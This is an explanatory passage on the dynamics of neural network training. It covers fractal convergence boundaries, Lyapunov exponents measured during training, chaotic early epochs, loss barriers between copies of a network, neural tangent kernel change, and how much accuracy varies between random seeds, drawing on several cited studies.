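Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied a model closely related to the one that explains the catapult. Its loss is ½(u·v − y)², where u and v are weight vectors and y is the target. They proved that for y = 0, training converges from almost every starting point if the learning rate η is below 4/S and fails if it is above, where S = |u|² + |v|² at the start. This is the 4/λ₀ limit of Lewkowycz and colleagues without the scaling by width. The boundary is smooth, and one can calculate it exactly before training.

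Adding weight decay of strength γ makes the boundary fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249 after allowing for symmetries, but leaves a safe region below it. For y = 0, almost every starting point converges if η is below 4/(S + 2γ). With S = 4 and γ = 0.1, this guaranteed limit is 0.95, compared with an exact limit of 1 without weight decay, so a small reduction in η is enough to avoid the unpredictable region in this model.

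### How much the fractal limits prediction

The fractal dimension D determines how much a more precise measurement helps near the boundary. In a two-dimensional grid, the share of settings whose outcome remains uncertain shrinks roughly as ε^(2−D), where ε is the error in the settings. Making ε ten times smaller reduces the uncertain share by a factor of 5.6 if D is 1.25, but by only about 5% if D is 1.98.

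These numbers apply to the area around the boundary, and Sohl-Dickstein did not measure how much of the whole range of settings it covers. He chose where to zoom by hand and notes that some stretches of the boundary are not fractal. For example, if the input layer's learning rate is very small, only the output layer learns, and the problem reduces to linear regression with a known solution.

For most forecasts, fine detail in the boundary matters far less than errors in estimating where the boundary lies. In Kalra and Barkeshli's two convolutional networks, the 2/λ₀ formula underestimated the largest usable learning rate by factors of about 9 and 24, errors too large for fine detail to explain. Anyone who only needs a safe rate can choose one well below the estimated limit.

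The fractal matters more to someone searching for the best settings because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, these are often close to the point of instability. Near that point, the solution that training reaches can also become hard to predict, as well as whether it converges. In Liang and Montúfar's model without weight decay, arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights can lead to solutions with very different sharpness, even though the boundary itself is smooth.

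A similar pattern appeared in a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 from one fixed set of starting weights. At moderate learning rates without momentum, the final sharpness stayed close to 2/η and changed smoothly with the rate. At the highest rates that still converged, tiny changes in the rate could move the final sharpness to almost any value below 2/η.

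## Chaotic behaviour in the first epochs of training

Very small changes to the starting weights can also change where training ends. *Chaos* here means that two copies of a network with almost equal weights move apart exponentially during training, even though both train on the same data with the same settings. The separation grows over training steps, not from layer to layer as in the random networks of the earlier sections, so even a network with a single hidden layer can be chaotic.

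If this early behaviour revealed how well the network will eventually perform, a few epochs of training could be enough for a forecast.

### The Lyapunov exponent of a training run

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* illustrates the idea with a single weight and the loss E = w⁴/4 − w²/2, which has minima at −1 and 1. Gradient descent then gives

w ← w − η(w³ − w)

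Near either minimum, each step multiplies the difference between two copies by 1 − 2η, so at η = 0.25 the difference halves with every step. At η = 2, the weight almost never settles. This is because, for w = √2 cos θ, the next weight is −√2 cos 3θ, so every step triples the angle and, on average, triples a small difference between the copies. After 17 steps, a difference of 10⁻⁸ grows to about 1.

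The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate of this growth,

Λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ) / d(0))

where d(t) is the distance between the copies after t steps. It is positive if they separate and negative if they converge. In the example it is −0.69 at η = 0.25 and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 at η = 2.

For a real network, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, who wrote the paper, estimate the exponent in four steps.

1. Draw random starting weights and make five copies, adding a different random number between −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸ to every weight and bias.
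2. Train the original and the copies with the same learning rate on the same data.
3. After each epoch, add up the absolute differences between the weights of each copy and those of the original, and average over the copies.
4. Plot the logarithm of this distance against time. The slope of the straight part is the exponent for that starting point.

They repeat this for 50 starting points and average the results. The straight part ends when the copies are about as far apart as they can get, so this chaos is transient, like the chaos over layers.

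### Training was fastest near the onset of chaos

The main experiment used a tanh network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and 50,890 parameters, trained on MNIST. Every step used all 60,000 training images, so one epoch was one step and the order of the data had no effect. The learning rate was constant within each run.

At a learning rate of 10, the distance between copies grew exponentially for about 30 epochs, with an average exponent of 0.68. This means that it roughly doubled with each epoch. At low learning rates, none of the 50 starting points showed exponential growth. The change came between rates of 1 and 10, and at about 7.5 nearly all starting points had a positive exponent. (A starting point counted if an exponential curve fitted the growth well and the exponent was above 0.05.)

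The average time to reach 90% test accuracy was shortest at about the same learning rate, 7.5. At higher rates, training slowed down even though nearly all starting points remained chaotic. At 20 the network learned nothing useful, so a positive exponent does not distinguish fast runs from failing ones.

The same pattern appeared with ReLU and sigmoid activations, with weight decay, in a small convolutional network, and on two other datasets, CIFAR-10 and the much smaller Iris. With sigmoid neurons, the fastest training matched the onset of chaos less closely, because training was about equally fast over a wide range of learning rates. With two hidden layers of 32 neurons each instead of one of 64, the shortest training time was about 20 times longer but still occurred near the onset of chaos.

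These results concern only the early part of learning. The target accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 30% on CIFAR-10, both slightly below Iyer and colleagues' figures for a linear classifier. Most of the networks also started with unusually large weights. According to the appendix, their variance was 1, over 400 times the Glorot value for the hidden layer of the MNIST network. Weights this large push most neurons into the flat parts of the tanh function, where gradients are small, which may be why a learning rate of 7.5 worked at all.

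The paper suggests finding the best learning rate before training, by bisecting between a rate where no starting point is chaotic and one where all are. But each trial requires training several copies of the network for dozens of epochs, and the losses from those runs already show at which rate the network learns fastest.

*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024), an earlier paper by part of the same team, studied a shallow network on a simple classification task. It found only hints of both regular and chaotic training, depending on the learning rate.

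The follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026), also reports that the time to 90% validation accuracy is shortest at a learning rate of about 7.5. It takes these times from the earlier experiment, so this is not a replication. The follow-up compresses the state of the network at each epoch into a single number, chosen to preserve the distances between epochs as well as possible, and the transition to chaos is still visible in that number.

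Jiménez-González and colleagues also trained 26 almost identical copies at each learning rate and compared where they ended. The end points lay close together at rates below about 7.5 and spread out at higher rates. They point out that runs ending in different minima can have almost indistinguishable accuracy curves.

### Does chaos cause the speed?

A large learning rate could produce both fast training and chaos without either causing the other. On the earlier quadratic loss with curvatures of 20 and 1, the slower of the two errors shrinks fastest at a learning rate of 2/21 ≈ 0.095, just below the limit of 0.1. Training at that rate is not chaotic, because the difference between two copies shrinks by the same factors as the errors. Training can therefore be fastest close to instability simply because larger steps move the weights further.

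The quadratic loss does not fully explain how the MNIST networks behaved, since they trained fastest at a learning rate where copies separated. Real networks can often train above the quadratic limit, as the catapult effect shows. In the MNIST experiment, the sharpness later settled near 2/η at learning rates of 7.5 and 10, so these networks were training at the edge of stability.

Chaos itself could help training. According to *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026), Kong and Tao proved that gradient descent with large steps becomes chaotic on certain losses with structure at several scales, and that this lets it escape local minima. However, the MNIST experiment does not show that runs at low learning rates were stuck in local minima, and they may just have been slow.

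Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, cite other work in which suppressing instability made training worse. In most of their own experiments, too, training performance was best at a learning rate where tiny changes to the starting weights altered the outcome. At lower rates the outcome became reproducible but performance fell. This comparison has the same weakness as the MNIST one, because lowering the learning rate changes the step size as well as the chaos. Separating the two effects would require reducing the chaos at a fixed learning rate and seeing whether training slows down.

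Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 1,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at each of 13 learning rates. Average final accuracy was highest at a rate of 0.5, and accuracy also varied least between runs at that rate. At 1.0, average accuracy was lower, and the estimated variance in the true quality of the networks was five times as large. Jordan conjectures that the best rate is generally the largest one that does not make some runs significantly better than others.

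### Copying a network partway through training

To find out when training settles into a particular solution, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used a method introduced by Frankle and colleagues. They trained a "parent" network for a chosen number of epochs, then made two copies, or "children", and continued training each on its own random batches of data. At the end, they tested whether the children were in the same region of low loss.

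The test computes the error at every point αw + (1 − α)w′ on the straight line between the two sets of final weights, w and w′, with α between 0 and 1. It then subtracts the average error of the two end points. The largest difference is the *error barrier*.

Two equally good networks can have a high barrier between them. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is ½(1 − uv)². The points (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, ½) all have zero loss. Halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both weights are 0 and the loss is ½, but halfway between (1, 1) and (2, ½) the loss is only 0.008. Low barriers are useful in practice because one can average the weights of the two networks without raising the loss much.

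Fort and colleagues mainly used ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Children that split at the start of training had a high barrier between them at the end. The barrier was almost zero if they split after the first two or three epochs, out of up to 200. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, and they report similar results in the appendix for a wider residual network and a simple convolutional one.

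Children in the same region still disagreed on some test images, though less often the later they split. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and measured both loss and curvature along the line between children. Children that split somewhat later could have almost no loss barrier between them but still have a ridge of higher curvature, so the time at which the outcome is settled depends on what one measures.

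Fort and colleagues call the first epochs "chaotic", but they did not measure a Lyapunov exponent. The child networks in their experiment received different batches at every step after the split, so the networks could have drifted apart even if training did not amplify small differences.

### The kernel changes at the same time

Fort and colleagues also tracked the NTK, which the theory of very wide networks assumes to be fixed. They measured how much it changed over intervals of 0.4 epochs, ignoring changes in its overall size. The kernel changed quickly at first, slowed down over the same few epochs in which the error barrier disappeared, and then kept changing at a low, steady rate.

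One experiment tested whether the early changes were useful by training a network normally up to some epoch, then replacing it with its linear approximation at that point and training the approximation, which keeps the kernel fixed. A kernel fixed after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of the kernel at initialisation. A kernel fixed after 30 to 90 epochs did about as well as normal training for the full 200.

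Large learning rates only partly explain why the fixed kernel did worse at first. When Fort and colleagues switched to a very low learning rate instead of fixing the kernel, ordinary training still beat the linear approximation, but only if they made the switch in the first few epochs.

This is a problem for forecasts that use the NTK at initialisation, such as the condition number κ and the mean predictor of Xiao and colleagues, because training largely replaces that kernel within a few epochs in networks of ordinary width. Measuring κ after those epochs might work better, although Fort and colleagues did not test whether the later kernel can rank different networks.

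### From a chaotic to a stable response

Two studies from 2025 trained two copies of a network on the same batches in the same order. The only difference between the copies was a single small change to the weights of one of them.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, perturbed two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, by 10⁻⁷ at different times during training on CIFAR-10. When they did this early, the resulting copies had a substantial loss barrier between them and disagreed on many test images. After a certain point, the perturbation had little effect. At about the same point, the NTK stopped changing rapidly and kept changing only within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone. These later changes were still useful, because test accuracy was higher the later they switched to a linear approximation.

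Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between two otherwise identical ResNet-20 networks. To check whether the trained networks differed only in the order of their neurons, they reordered the neurons of one to match the other. This did not lower the barrier, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

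| Study | Network | Difference between the copies | When the response becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | ResNet-20 | different batches after the split | after 2 to 3 epochs |
| Zhou and colleagues | VGG-16 | one change of 10⁻⁷ | around step 2,500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-20 | one change of 10⁻⁷ | between steps 100 and 500 |
| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20 | one change, as small as a single weight | much more stable after 0.5% of training |

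Kwok and colleagues found that networks continued to become more stable throughout training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. A longer warm-up, larger batches, and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but combining the longer warm-up with the wider, shallower network did not remove the barrier for changes made at the start of training.

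Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training, which seems to contradict the MNIST experiment. However, their training procedure was very different, with small batches, warm-up and a falling learning rate. They may also have missed a short exponential phase. The distance curves for perturbations of very different sizes were almost the same, as one would expect if small differences grow quickly and then level off.

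The response is also not always more stable in a network that has trained for longer. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on new tasks, the model with the most previous training had the highest barriers on two of the tasks. Fine-tuning the language model OLMo on school mathematics problems gave a similar result. The evidence for a single early transition comes mostly from image classifiers trained from scratch.

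### Different solutions with nearly the same accuracy

Two networks separated by a barrier can be equally good. To measure how much test accuracy varies between runs, Jordan trained a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to the images. After 64 epochs, average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points.

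Most of this difference was luck. Jordan divided the test images into two halves and selected the quarter of the networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average. With a test set of 10,000 images, accuracy varies by chance even among networks that would do equally well on an unlimited supply of images. After removing this effect, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. For runs of 4 epochs it was 0.52 points, so shorter training left real differences in quality.

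This also helps explain why, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), accuracy varied between runs by about the same amount whether training lasted 50 epochs or 2,000. Longer training cannot remove variation that comes from the limited size of the test set.

Jordan's result limits how well any measurement of an individual starting point can predict final accuracy. If the settings are good and training is long enough, final accuracy hardly differs between random draws. The large differences in earlier sections were between settings, such as weight variances, depths or learning rates. Even if we could forecast perfectly which region of low loss a network will reach, we would learn very little about its accuracy.

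Such a forecast may not be possible anyway. Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks. Their main example was a 12-layer tanh network on MNIST with half of the labels scrambled. Training shrank some neurons in the last hidden layer to zero, and they treated each set of vanished neurons as a different outcome. On a grid of 255 × 255 starting points, they found 1,772 outcomes, closely mixed together.

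They then measured how often two nearby starting points led to different outcomes. This share did not fall as the distance between the points shrank by ten orders of magnitude, so measuring the starting weights more precisely did not help predict the outcome. Even when two networks differed only in the last binary digit of their weights, they reached different outcomes 48% of the time. Prediction is harder here than at the fractal boundary between convergence and divergence, where greater precision slowly reduces the uncertainty.

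The networks learned much more similar functions than these outcomes suggest. Two networks with nearly identical starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of images, however close the starting points were. Ly and Gong also report that generalisation error is larger when such networks disagree more. The disagreement could therefore be used to estimate performance, but only after both networks have finished training.

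### When the early phase affects performance

In some settings, the random seed does make a real difference to quality. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the estimated true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Differences between runs were also larger when the test images were unlike the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

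Training a language model from scratch can fail with some random seeds. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared three runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed in starting weights and data order, and one failed to learn. Sensitivity to small changes would be a poor early warning of such failures, because successful networks are also very sensitive at the start of training.

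The data that a network sees early in training can also affect its final performance. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters that first trained on a different kind of data ended with a substantially higher loss on English text than models that saw the English text first. Changing the order of the data is a far larger intervention than changing a weight by 10⁻⁸, and its effect does not depend on chaos. Because the difference came from the order of the data, nobody could have predicted it from the starting weights alone.
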